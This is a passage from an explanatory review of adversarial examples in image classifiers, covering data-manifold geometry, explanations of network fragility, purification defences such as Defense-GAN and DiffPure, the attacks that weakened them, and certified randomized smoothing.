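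Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which do very well on the planes, also fail on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) explains that a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to points on the inner sphere than to other outer points. With 25 million training points on each sphere, a typical outer input is about 1.61 from the nearest outer training point and 1.44 from the nearest inner one.

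However, sparse sampling doesn't make errors unavoidable. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the ReLU experiment in 10 to 90 dimensions, and their attack eventually found no errors on the manifold. In 90 dimensions, a new input on the inner sphere would still be a distance of about 1 from the nearest training point, much too far for the covering theorems to apply. The result suggests that these networks extrapolate better than the theorems' worst case, although a failed attack doesn't prove that there are no errors.

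High codimension and high intrinsic dimension can therefore each cause vulnerability without the other. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* says that the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because other experiments have also found them on the manifold.

### Curved manifolds and deeper networks

The proof by Melamed and colleagues requires directions in which every training input is zero. A curved manifold may leave no such directions. The direction perpendicular to a circle at one point is tangent to it a quarter of the way round, so training changes the weights in that direction. A sphere centred at the origin in 500 dimensions extends in all 500, so training changes the weights in every direction. Melamed and colleagues pose the general curved case as an open problem, asking which manifolds, distributions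 and networks produce small adversarial perturbations perpendicular to the manifold.

Even a nearly flat dataset may not satisfy the assumption. Reportedly, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, but the other 5% is enough for training to change weights in the remaining directions.

The theory of deeper networks is more advanced for random weights than for trained ones. Earlier proofs cover fully connected ReLU networks with several layers, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) addresses convolutional ones. These results describe networks before training, and training may not preserve the properties of random weights.

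Experiments on curved manifolds find the same vulnerability. In *Distance Learner*, Chetan and Kwatra (2022) used concentric spheres and intertwined spirals, both with intrinsic dimension 50, in a 500-dimensional space. Ordinary networks made no errors on random test points but had adversarial examples. The attacks could move points in any direction, so the results don't show how much of the vulnerability was off the manifold.

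As a remedy, they train a network to predict an input's distance from each class's manifold. They create training examples by moving a point a short way along the manifold and then a known distance away from it. The network outputs the class with the smallest predicted distance, and it can abstain if every distance is large. This network was much more robust than an ordinary one and about as robust as an adversarially trained one.

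This method requires knowing which directions lead off the manifold. For the spirals, Chetan and Kwatra first tried to estimate those directions from neighbouring training points, but the estimates were too inaccurate. They used the exact formula instead, and no such formula is available for photographs.

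## Do adversarial images leave the data manifold?

Experiments on real images have to approximate the manifold. Whether adversarial images lie on the manifold affects how much additional data can help. More natural images fill gaps along the manifold but provide no examples off it.

### Letters with a known generator

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) avoided the approximation in one experiment by making their own images. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them to produce a million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Six numbers specify each transformation, and a program turns the letter, the font and these numbers into an image. The possible images of one letter in one font therefore form a manifold of intrinsic dimension 6 in a 784-dimensional space.

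Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on the letters and attacked them with a gradient-based method that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. For each of 4,377 adversarial images, they searched for the transformation that produced the closest image. The search almost always returned the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about as large as the perturbation. They conclude that the attacks leave the manifold almost at a right angle.

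The search kept the letter and font fixed, so an image in another font could have been closer. More seriously, the experiment did not include a comparison with random noise, which was also missing for the angles in the circle experiments. Here a random perturbation would typically have 99.6% of its length at right angles to a flat six-dimensional manifold. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial images leave the manifold, but not that they do so more than random noise would.

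### Approximating the manifold with neighbouring images

The other three datasets, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST (a larger dataset similar to MNIST) and CelebA, consist of real images. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which the networks had to classify as male or female.

For EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near a test image x with a flat surface through x, spanned by the directions from x to the 50 training images closest to the adversarial image. The distance from the adversarial image to this surface was again nearly the full length of the perturbation.

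This surface is a crude substitute for the manifold. A straight line between two handwritten digits passes through overlays of the two, so the surface contains images that nobody would write. It also misses natural digits where the manifold curves away from it. A comparison with noise is also missing here. A random perturbation would have about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions.

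The measure does distinguish some adversarial images from others. Those that Stutz and colleagues produced with a learned generator, described below, were clearly closer to the surface than ordinary ones. On EMNIST, the basic conclusion hardly needs a measurement, because some background pixels have the same value in every natural image, and any perturbation that changes one of them moves the image off the manifold.

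Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect right angles. If a well-trained network has the same loss at every natural input near x, the loss has no slope along the manifold. Its gradient at x must then be perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient starts in that direction. The argument covers only the start of the attack, and its assumption fails wherever the network makes mistakes on nearby natural inputs.

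### Searching for errors on the manifold

To look for such mistakes, Stutz and colleagues trained a generator for each class. Some defences use the same kind of generator to clean up their inputs. In each one, an encoder compresses an image into a code of ten numbers, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. A third network learns to distinguish decoded images from real ones, which pushes the decoder to produce realistic images.

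The attack changes each number in an image's code by at most 0.3 and looks for a decoded image that the classifier gets wrong. Each decoder was trained on only one class, so Stutz and colleagues assume that the altered image still belongs to that class. For the synthetic letters, they could also use the exact generator and search over the transformations directly.

On-manifold adversarial examples existed for all four datasets, although they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. Ordinary perturbations looked like noise, but on-manifold ones changed the content of the image. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

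The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the generator. A decoder trained on 8s can produce a shape that is not an 8, or not a digit at all, and a classifier's answer for such an image is not evidence about its errors on natural images. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their generated letters are not strictly on the true manifold and that most of their on-manifold examples for CelebA are not very realistic. The synthetic letters made with the exact generator avoid this problem and provide the strongest evidence that on-manifold errors exist.

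Separate decoders also require knowing the image's class in advance. When Stutz and colleagues used one generator for all classes, they reduced the permitted change from 0.3 to 0.1, but some altered images still became images of another class.

### On-manifold robustness and ordinary accuracy

Every on-manifold adversarial example is a natural input that the classifier gets wrong, so it is an ordinary classification error. On-manifold attacks can still succeed when the error rate is low. The networks trained on 500-dimensional spheres classified every random test point correctly, yet most inputs had a misclassified point nearby.

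Stutz and colleagues tested the connection by training five networks at each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The relationship was close for the letters and EMNIST but looser for Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images resembled real errors less. The attacks had only about six to ten directions to search, so rare errors could lie in fewer directions than on the spheres. This may explain why test error was a better guide to on-manifold robustness here.

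By contrast, the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed as test error fell, except on adversarially trained networks. For one type of network, it stayed near 100%, too high to reveal any relationship with test error. But L2-norm attacks succeeded less often, and their success rate was also roughly constant.

Training with on-manifold adversarial examples instead improved accuracy on the letters, especially when there were few training images, but had no effect on ordinary robustness. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and nearly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator was worse. Replacing the generator with adversarially chosen shifts, shears, scalings and rotations restored the gain.

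These results show that two requirements of the tube result are separate. More natural training data made the networks more accurate along the manifold but did not enlarge the robust balls around the training points, and without larger balls a δ-cover guarantees nothing off the manifold. Adversarial training did enlarge the balls, but on the synthetic letters it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

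### How far a network's classes extend

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli take a different approach in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They ignore the data manifold and study the set of all images that a network assigns to a particular class with more than 90% probability. They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold*, but it need not contain any natural images.

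To sample this set, they start from an image of uniform random noise. They repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the probability of the chosen class, keeping all values between 0 and 1, and stop as soon as the probability passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The *participation ratio* uses the variances λ_j of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j².

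The first estimate equals 3,072 if CIFAR-10 images vary equally in every direction, and 1 if they vary in only one. The second estimate compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. These distances become more similar as the dimension rises.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no robustness to attack, and about 10 for natural images of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network's classes fill nearly all of image space, so that every image is close to every class.

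#### How much of the dimension comes from the noise?

Strictly, this set has dimension 3,072 for every network with continuous outputs, robust or not. If a network assigns a class more than 90% probability on one image, it also does so on all sufficiently similar images, so the set contains a small ball around each image in its interior. The two estimates therefore measure how the samples are spread out, which depends on where the sampling starts.

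Uniform noise varies equally in every direction. For N independent noise images with D coordinates, the expected participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With a million images and D = 3,072, this gives 3,063, almost exactly the value for the standard network. A rough calculation for the neighbour method gives about 470 for the same noise, close to the reported 500. The match also holds for ImageNet, where Salvatore and colleagues report over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528 for a standard network, and the formula gives about 130,800 for a million noise images.

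Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far the starting images moved. For the least robust networks, the distance was close to zero, so the samples are almost unchanged noise and have the same dimension as the noise, which explains the close match. In an experiment with CLIP, a network that matches images to text, a prompt of random letters gave the same dimension as descriptions of real scenes, which fits this explanation.

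Starting from photographs would probably give a very different participation ratio, even with the same network and class. In an appendix, Salvatore and colleagues started from natural images of other classes, but they measured only distance, which was slightly shorter than from noise. Moving photographs by such small amounts would leave their variances almost unchanged, so the participation ratio should stay near that of the original photographs.

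A small change to almost any noise image or photograph is enough to make a standard network confident in any chosen class. This finding doesn't depend on an estimate of dimension. A certificate with a useful radius would have to rule out such changes.

#### The trend across 18 networks

The trend mentioned earlier, in which more robust networks have lower-dimensional classes, comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Their accuracy under attack at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 ranged from zero to more than 70%. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, it was 133 for dogs and 80 for deer.

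The starting noise alone cannot explain these low values. For the classes with the lowest dimension, the average squared distance from the starting image was about 600, more than the 512 between two unrelated noise images, so the samples no longer resembled the noise they started from. Some looked like horses, dogs or deer, although sampling began with noise and used no photographs.

But samples with a participation ratio of 250 can still vary in all 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the sampling left the noise intact and added a pattern that varied in ten directions. If the pattern supplied 19% of the total variance, the ratio would fall from 3,072 to 250. The method itself also produces part of the trend, because images have to move farther to change class in a more robust network, and moving them farther gives them more in common.

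Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension explains the short distances, using a model in which a class fills an ellipsoid at a random place in the cube. A random image's squared distance to the ellipsoid is about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072. But a perturbation within the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255 has a squared length of at most about 3. So in this model, high dimension alone doesn't bring the classes close enough for adversarial examples, and their shape and size also matter.

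### Adversarial directions around a photograph

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, asked in how many directions from a photograph another class is nearby. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the output, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions.

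In an ordinarily trained network, the tenth direction still reached another class within an L2 distance of 0.25 for 89% of the images, and within 0.5 for all of them. In an adversarially trained network, the first direction reached another class within 0.5 for only 28% of the images, and the tenth for 4%. The distances grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions.

They also tested random combinations of the 50 directions and found that the boundary was usually close in those directions too. This evidence is less complete because they left out every combination whose boundary point had pixel values outside the permitted range. This sometimes removed more than half the combinations, which may have been the ones with the most distant boundaries. The results still count strongly against an early idea that adversarial examples lie in rare, isolated pockets.

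The number of directions also limits what share of them can lie along the manifold. Suppose CIFAR-10 images of one class lie on a manifold of intrinsic dimension 20, in line with the neighbour estimate. The on-manifold directions at an image then form a 20-dimensional tangent space. For any 50 perpendicular directions of equal length, at most 20/50 of their total squared length can lie in this space, so at least 60% must lie off the manifold. For random directions the off-manifold share would exceed 99%, so this calculation also gives no reason to think that attacks point off the manifold more than random directions do.

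Adversarial training changed the boundary's distance from the test images and made it flatter near them. Training method mattered much more than network design or accuracy. This supports the view that fragility depends on what a network has learned and is not determined by the position of the images.

#### Higher resolution

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* measures how much of the input space real images occupy. It encloses each class in a box aligned with the images' principal directions, at resolutions from 32 to 96 pixels per side. For a dataset of vegetable seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.45 at 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96. The class thus filled a rapidly shrinking share of the cube, as localization requires.

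The boxes are probably too small. Each class had only 300 original images, and computing a volume required at least as many images as coordinates, so the study generated about 100 altered copies of each image. These copies cannot show how far a new photograph would lie outside the box. A robust classifier also needs the boxes of different classes to be separate, and the study did not measure whether they were.

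If real classes are this localized, Shafahi and colleagues' impossibility theorem gives no useful bound for them. The 192 networks in the study were still vulnerable. On all three datasets, including the one discussed earlier, higher resolution lowered the necessary change per pixel but not the total L2 length. For the most robust networks, the average squared change per pixel fell by factors of about 6 to 23.

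Attackers could also choose which wrong class the model predicted. This required larger perturbations than causing any misclassification, but the difference shrank as resolution rose, and the attack worked for every pair of original and target classes. The study proves a theorem that predicts this trend, but the proof requires each class to have a bounded density, which the study's own measurements contradict. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

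### Competing explanations

The experiments consistently indicate that ordinary adversarial images are off the manifold, at least in the weak sense that random noise is too. They don't explain why networks change their output there. Three explanations have attracted attention, and they are at least partly compatible.

#### A boundary that clings to the manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that training has two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves very close to the whole image manifold. In the second, shallow dimples form in the boundary and place it on the correct side of each training example. The network also develops steep slopes at right angles to the manifold, since it can use these directions without affecting its score on natural images. An adversarial perturbation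 then only has to cross a shallow dimple to change the network's classification.

This would explain why perturbations look like noise and why the boundary is close in so many directions. Melamed and colleagues' later proof describes a different mechanism, in which the off-manifold slopes are left over from random initial weights. Training could create off-manifold slopes only if the images curve or spread into those directions.

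The measurements by Salvatore and colleagues are a problem for the model. If the boundary lay close to the image manifold in particular, photographs should be much closer to other classes than noise images are, but in their experiment they were only slightly closer. The test is imperfect because they measured the distance to an image classified with 90% confidence, not to the boundary, and gradient ascent may not find the shortest path. Still, the result suggests that the boundary of a standard network passes close to nearly every image, including those far from the manifold.

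#### Faint patterns that predict the class

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that networks rely on *non-robust features*, which are patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class of natural images. An attacker changes the output by replacing the faint patterns of one class with those of another.

Their best-known experiment tests whether perturbations contain such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) summarises the procedure as attacking images towards a wrong class, labelling them with that class and training a new network on them. Every label looks wrong to a person, but the new network classifies clean images correctly, so the perturbations must contain information about the real classes.

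Leftover random weights cannot explain this result, because a perturbation based on one network's random weights would not help a new network learn anything about photographs. Some other mechanism must be at least partly responsible.

The explanation is compatible with adversarial images leaving the manifold. In Prach and Lampert's constructed dataset, for example, reversing the tiny coordinate makes it indicate a different class from the large ones, which never happens in natural data. The altered input is therefore off the manifold, even though the coordinate predicts the class perfectly on it.

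Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features would not explain why the dimension of a robust network's classes shrinks as a whole. This objection is weak because the dimension estimates depend heavily on the starting noise.

#### More features than neurons

Gorton and Lewis offer a mechanism based on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, so additional features must overlap. On natural inputs only a few features are active at once, and the interference between them stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature. If feature i has activation a_i and overlaps with the target by an amount c_i, the target receives a false signal of

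a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + ... + a_m c_m,

which can be large even when every term is small.

They tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition, which generally made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference was about twice as large in the non-robust one.

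The evidence from a real classifier is less direct. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders, which are trained to describe a layer's activity with a small number of features, to versions of an 18-layer ImageNet network. The autoencoders described robust versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack hardly changed it.

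Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet vary superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot determine how much of such a network's vulnerability superposition causes. The small networks also reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them. In the superposition account, an adversarial image activates a combination of features that natural images rarely activate together. That would make the image unnatural in terms of the network's features, although the overlapping features could still be useful, as in the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues.

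The predictive-features account has the most direct evidence of the three, because the experiment with wrong labels tests what the perturbations contain. Superposition is a plausible account of how a network stores such features. The clinging-boundary account describes the resulting geometry, but its distinctive claim about the image manifold fits the distance measurements least well.

### When people see another class too

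All of this assumes that the perturbed image still belongs to its original class. Stutz and colleagues show how this assumption can fail in a simple dataset that Tsipras and colleagues (2018) had used to derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness. In a two-dimensional version, each point belongs to class +1 or −1. Its first coordinate equals its class with 90% probability, and its second is drawn from a bell curve centred on 3 for class +1 and on −3 for class −1.

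In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, an input of class +1 lies at (−1, 3), where the first coordinate happens to be misleading, and an attacker can move the second coordinate by 6, to −3. At (−1, −3), class −1 is hundreds of millions of times more likely than class +1, so a classifier is right to change its output. Whether this counts as an attack depends on the definition. Stutz and colleagues require an adversarial example to keep its most probable class, so by their definition this case doesn't prove that accuracy and robustness conflict.

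An attack within a radius of 8/255 can sometimes change the class of a photograph, although this radius was long assumed to be too small to do so. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, about three points above the previous best. The paper's fitted trends suggested that some attacked images would remain misclassified however much data and computation were used. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that the network got wrong.

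Bartoldson and colleagues call such images invalid, since a network shouldn't have to recover a class that people cannot see. Some of these images may have become ambiguous rather than clear pictures of something else, and some may have been hard to recognise even before the attack because CIFAR-10 images are so small.

Some of the perturbations that Paiton and colleagues found for their adversarially trained network point towards another class. Ships that the network mistook for cars had acquired shapes like wheels, and the researchers judge that one of them, altered by an L2 distance of 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance. A horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse. For comparison, a perturbation within the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74.

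Attacking a robust network can therefore require a visible change that moves the image towards the manifold of another class, whereas a faint, noise-like perturbation is enough to change a standard network's output. If the image reaches the other class while still inside the certified ball, a valid certificate guarantees some wrong answers, because the network must give images from both classes the same label. This happened with the altered MNIST digits.

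## Defences that project inputs onto a learned manifold

If adversarial perturbations work by taking an image off the data manifold, moving the image back should undo them. If the learned manifold were exact, this would be a complete defence against perturbations shorter than the separation radius, because the natural input closest to the perturbed image would belong to the original class, as with a nearest-neighbour classifier on a dense sample. Even a classifier that is right only on natural inputs would classify the perturbed image correctly if it first replaced the image with that closest natural input. In the example with two segments, projection would move (3, 0.4) back to (3, 0).

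In practice, defences have to learn the manifold from images, and they can fail in three ways. The learned manifold may differ from the true one. The projection may return an image of another class. The classifier may also misclassify the natural image that the projection returns, which can be up to twice the perturbation's length from the original. Projection cannot remove this third kind of adversarial example because it is already on the manifold.

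### Searching the range of a generator

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) represents the manifold with a generator G that turns a short code z into an image, similar to the generators Stutz and colleagues used to search for on-manifold errors. The learned manifold is the set of all images G(z). The defence classifies an input x in three steps.

1. Choose ten codes at random.
2. From each code, take 200 steps of gradient descent to reduce the distance between G(z) and x.
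3. Classify the closest generated image instead of x.

On MNIST, a one-step gradient attack with an L-infinity radius of 0.3 lowered one classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%, and Defense-GAN raised it to 98.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN raised accuracy under the same attack from 10.2% to 87.9%.

The attacker in these tests knew about the defence, but had to compute gradients through all 200 steps of the search. Samangouei and colleagues counted this difficulty as an advantage, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats it as a weakness of the test. One of the attacks had no limit on the size of its perturbations, so it could in principle have turned any digit into another. It fooled the defended classifiers at most 30% of the time, so the gradients were evidently useless.

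The 2018 study therefore attacked Defense-GAN with an approximation. The attack ran the projection as usual but computed gradients as if the projection had left the image unchanged. Accuracy fell to 55%. The same approximation worked against PixelDefend, which searches near the input for the image most probable under a generative model. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

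Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues later reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% in a revised version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). They searched directly for a code whose image was close to the original digit but misclassified. Defense-GAN's search is inexact and moves even generated images slightly, so they also required the error to survive small random shifts. They allowed large perturbations, with an L2 length of up to about 4, whereas an average length of 1.45 was enough to fool the undefended classifier in the 2018 study.

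### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images gradually, and it can generate a new image by starting from pure noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use one to clean up an input x. Their method, DiffPure, first computes

√α · x + √(1 − α) · n,

where n is Gaussian noise and α is between 0 and 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh randomness at each one, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. On CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. Relative to an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17, more than five times the usual attack limit of 8/255.

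The noise is meant to mask the perturbation while leaving the image recognisable. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original, but the bound is loose. For CIFAR-10 at this noise level, one of its terms is about 14, eight times the largest L2 perturbation possible at 8/255. The bound therefore doesn't show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

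In its first results, DiffPure outperformed adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it kept 70.64% accuracy under a standard set of attacks at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it kept 40.93%, compared with 37.89%. But one of the paper's own experiments gave reason for caution, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack dropped to 39.86% when the diffusion model removed noise without adding fresh randomness, even though accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

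#### Better gradients

Computing exact gradients through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximations. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a shorter version of the denoising process to get better gradients, and the resulting attack was much more effective against DiffPure and GDMP, a related purifier. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient and found that DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 45.83%, almost the same as Lee and Kim's figure.

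The approximation that defeated PixelDefend had worked poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression change an image so little that an attacker can ignore them when computing gradients. A diffusion purifier makes large changes even to clean images, so ignoring it gives the attacker a misleading direction.

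In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) separated the effect of purification from that of randomness by fixing the random noise and letting the attacker use the same noise as the defence.

| Re-evaluation | Dataset and purifier | Accuracy under the weaker attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 74.38% | 46.84% | Better gradients |
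| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10, GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% | Better gradients |
| Yuezhang and Wei | CIFAR-10, DiffPure-type | 71.9% | 23.7% | Known noise |
| Yuezhang and Wei | ImageNet, guided diffusion | 63.7% | 29.5% | Known noise |

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had run a similar test with known noise. Yuezhang and Wei give its CIFAR-10 result as 16.8%. The 2024 study concludes that diffusion purifiers rely on randomness to evade attacks and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. The second claim seems too strong, since an undefended network would keep almost no accuracy under such an attack.

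#### Is it fair to reveal the noise?

An attacker would not normally know which random numbers the defence will use. The usual alternative is to average gradients over many random draws, which lowered accuracy only to 59.3% in Yuezhang and Wei's CIFAR-10 test. The figures with known noise therefore overstate what an attacker can achieve with a single attempt.

An attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If purification leads to a wrong answer 10% of the time for a particular attacked image, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one error. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests with one attempt per image underestimate this risk. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reaches the same conclusion and reports that diffusion purification collapses once an evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submissions.

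*TARO* (2026) applied an attack from *DiffBreak* that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which diffusion models do not easily remove. A DiffPure variant and a one-step denoiser both fell to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This attack limits how different the image looks instead of using an L-infinity radius, so the result is not directly comparable with those in the table. TARO's own purifier was substantially more robust, though no outside group has yet reported an attack designed to break it.

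*Keep It Real* (2025) illustrates how much computation such tests can require. Attacking a weak purifier with only nine diffusion steps took two days on two data-centre graphics processors. Accuracy fell to an average of 28.1% on 64 images that the system had initially classified correctly. A less computationally intensive attack on a diffusion purifier had found no useful gradients. The computation required may deter some attackers, but it is not evidence that the surrounding inputs are safe.

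### What purification does to an image

Yuezhang and Wei found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images increased their average L2 distance from the clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. Purification also reduced their structural similarity to the originals, by a standard measure. So purification does not work by restoring the original image.

With the noise fixed, however, purification brings perturbed versions of the same image closer together. A cloud of perturbed copies shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, and its centre moved to the purified version of the clean image. As Yuezhang and Wei increased the amount of noise, the cloud shrank more, with the ratio of its final to initial radius falling from 0.55 to 0.20, and accuracy under attack with known noise rose from 0.1% to 35.3%.

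A Gaussian distribution shows why the compression depends on direction. Suppose the data have variance σ_i² in direction i, and purification takes a small step of size h towards higher probability, following the gradient of the log density. A deviation in direction i then shrinks by the factor

1 − h/σ_i².

Natural images vary little in off-manifold directions, so deviations there shrink quickly, while on-manifold deviations hardly change. Yuezhang and Wei found a similar pattern in diffusion models, although they identified the two kinds of direction from the model rather than from a known data manifold.

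The purifier behaves roughly as a projection should, but it shrinks perturbations less than an exact projection would. If CIFAR-10 images lay on a flat manifold of dimension 20, an exact projection would shrink a random perturbation to √(20/3072), or 8%, of its length. The purifier left 24%. An attacker can also choose directions that shrink less than random ones.

### Which part of the projection fails?

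Attacks on Defense-GAN provide the most direct evidence of errors on a learned manifold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* searched among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce and found an adversarial example for every digit it attacked. The average L2 perturbation was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. Restricting the attacker to the learned manifold made attacks harder but did not prevent them, because even a perfect projection would have left these images unchanged.

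This experiment does not show whether the classifier is wrong on natural digits or the generator produces unnatural ones. Jalal and colleagues provide some evidence that the classifier is wrong. They combined ordinary adversarial training with training on pairs of similar generated images to which the classifier had given different outputs. The resulting classifier was 96.26% accurate on MNIST test digits attacked within an L2 radius of 1.5, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method. If the errors had occurred only on unnatural images, correcting them would probably not have improved accuracy on perturbed real digits so much.

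Other results suggest that the learned manifold can be wrong, because it contains unnatural images. Samangouei and colleagues found that too many search steps made Defense-GAN less accurate under attack, because the generated image began to reproduce some of the perturbation. Nie and colleagues saw a similar pattern on face photographs with another generator. Finding the generator's latent code by slow search gave 97.76% accuracy on clean images and 10.80% under attack, while predicting it directly with a network gave 93.95% and 75.00%. The search reconstructed the image more closely, so it preserved more of both the face and the perturbation. The true difference in robustness may be smaller, because the attack used approximate gradients, which work best when purification changes the image least.

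*When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?* (Chandramoorthy and de Clercq, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, small learning errors shift generated images along the data manifold and not away from it. The theorem covers generating images from noise, but if it also applied to purification with a diffusion model, the purifier could return realistic images and still move some of them into the wrong class.

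Evidence suggests that purification sometimes changes an image's class. When Nie and colleagues slightly increased the noise, DiffPure's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 91.03% to 89.02%. Kassis and colleagues prove that gradient-based attacks on the whole system mainly affect the diffusion model, not the classifier, and steer the diffusion model's output towards an adversarial distribution. This result is more consistent with the projection moving an image to the wrong class than with the classifier mislabelling a correctly restored image.

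Ordinary attacks may still leave the manifold despite these failures, and projection often undoes attacks designed for the classifier alone. But that success is weak evidence that the attacks leave the manifold, because simple changes to the input that use no model of the manifold can also help. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With added Gaussian noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

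### Certifying a denoiser and classifier together

A defender can reduce the risk from repeated attempts by purifying many noisy copies of an image and taking a majority vote. Randomized smoothing uses such a vote and adds a robustness certificate. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that smoothing normally requires a base classifier trained on noisy images. Salman and colleagues (2020) avoided this requirement by putting a denoiser in front of an existing classifier, and Carlini and colleagues (2022) used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser.

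*Beyond Classification* (2025) sets out the procedure. For each copy of an input x, the system adds Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ and rescales the result to √α_t · (x + δ). It chooses the diffusion step t so that

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t,

which matches the noise level the model learned to remove at that step. The model denoises the copy, usually in one pass to save time, and the classifier labels it. The share of votes for each class then determines the certified radius, as in ordinary smoothing.

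Carlini and colleagues reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for the original smoothing method in 2019. DensePure, the slower diffusion method in Emmanouilidis and colleagues' comparison, had 67.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, but on a different set of test images.

More denoising steps do not always help. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that the extra steps in DensePure and in its own method add randomness, which makes the votes less consistent. Taking a majority vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy increased certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images. This majority vote made the votes more consistent on easy images but could reinforce a wrong answer on harder ones.

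#### Why a wrong manifold model does not invalidate the certificate

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including the denoiser followed by the original classifier, since together they take a noisy image and return a class. If the denoiser is itself random, the vote shares include that randomness. The proof does not require the denoised image to be natural, close to the original or even recognisable.

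A poor model of the manifold therefore reduces the number of useful certificates without making any of them false. If the denoiser often turns noisy images of dogs into images of cats, fewer noisy copies are classified as "dog", so the certified radius shrinks or the system certifies the wrong class. Both outcomes lower certified accuracy on labelled test images.

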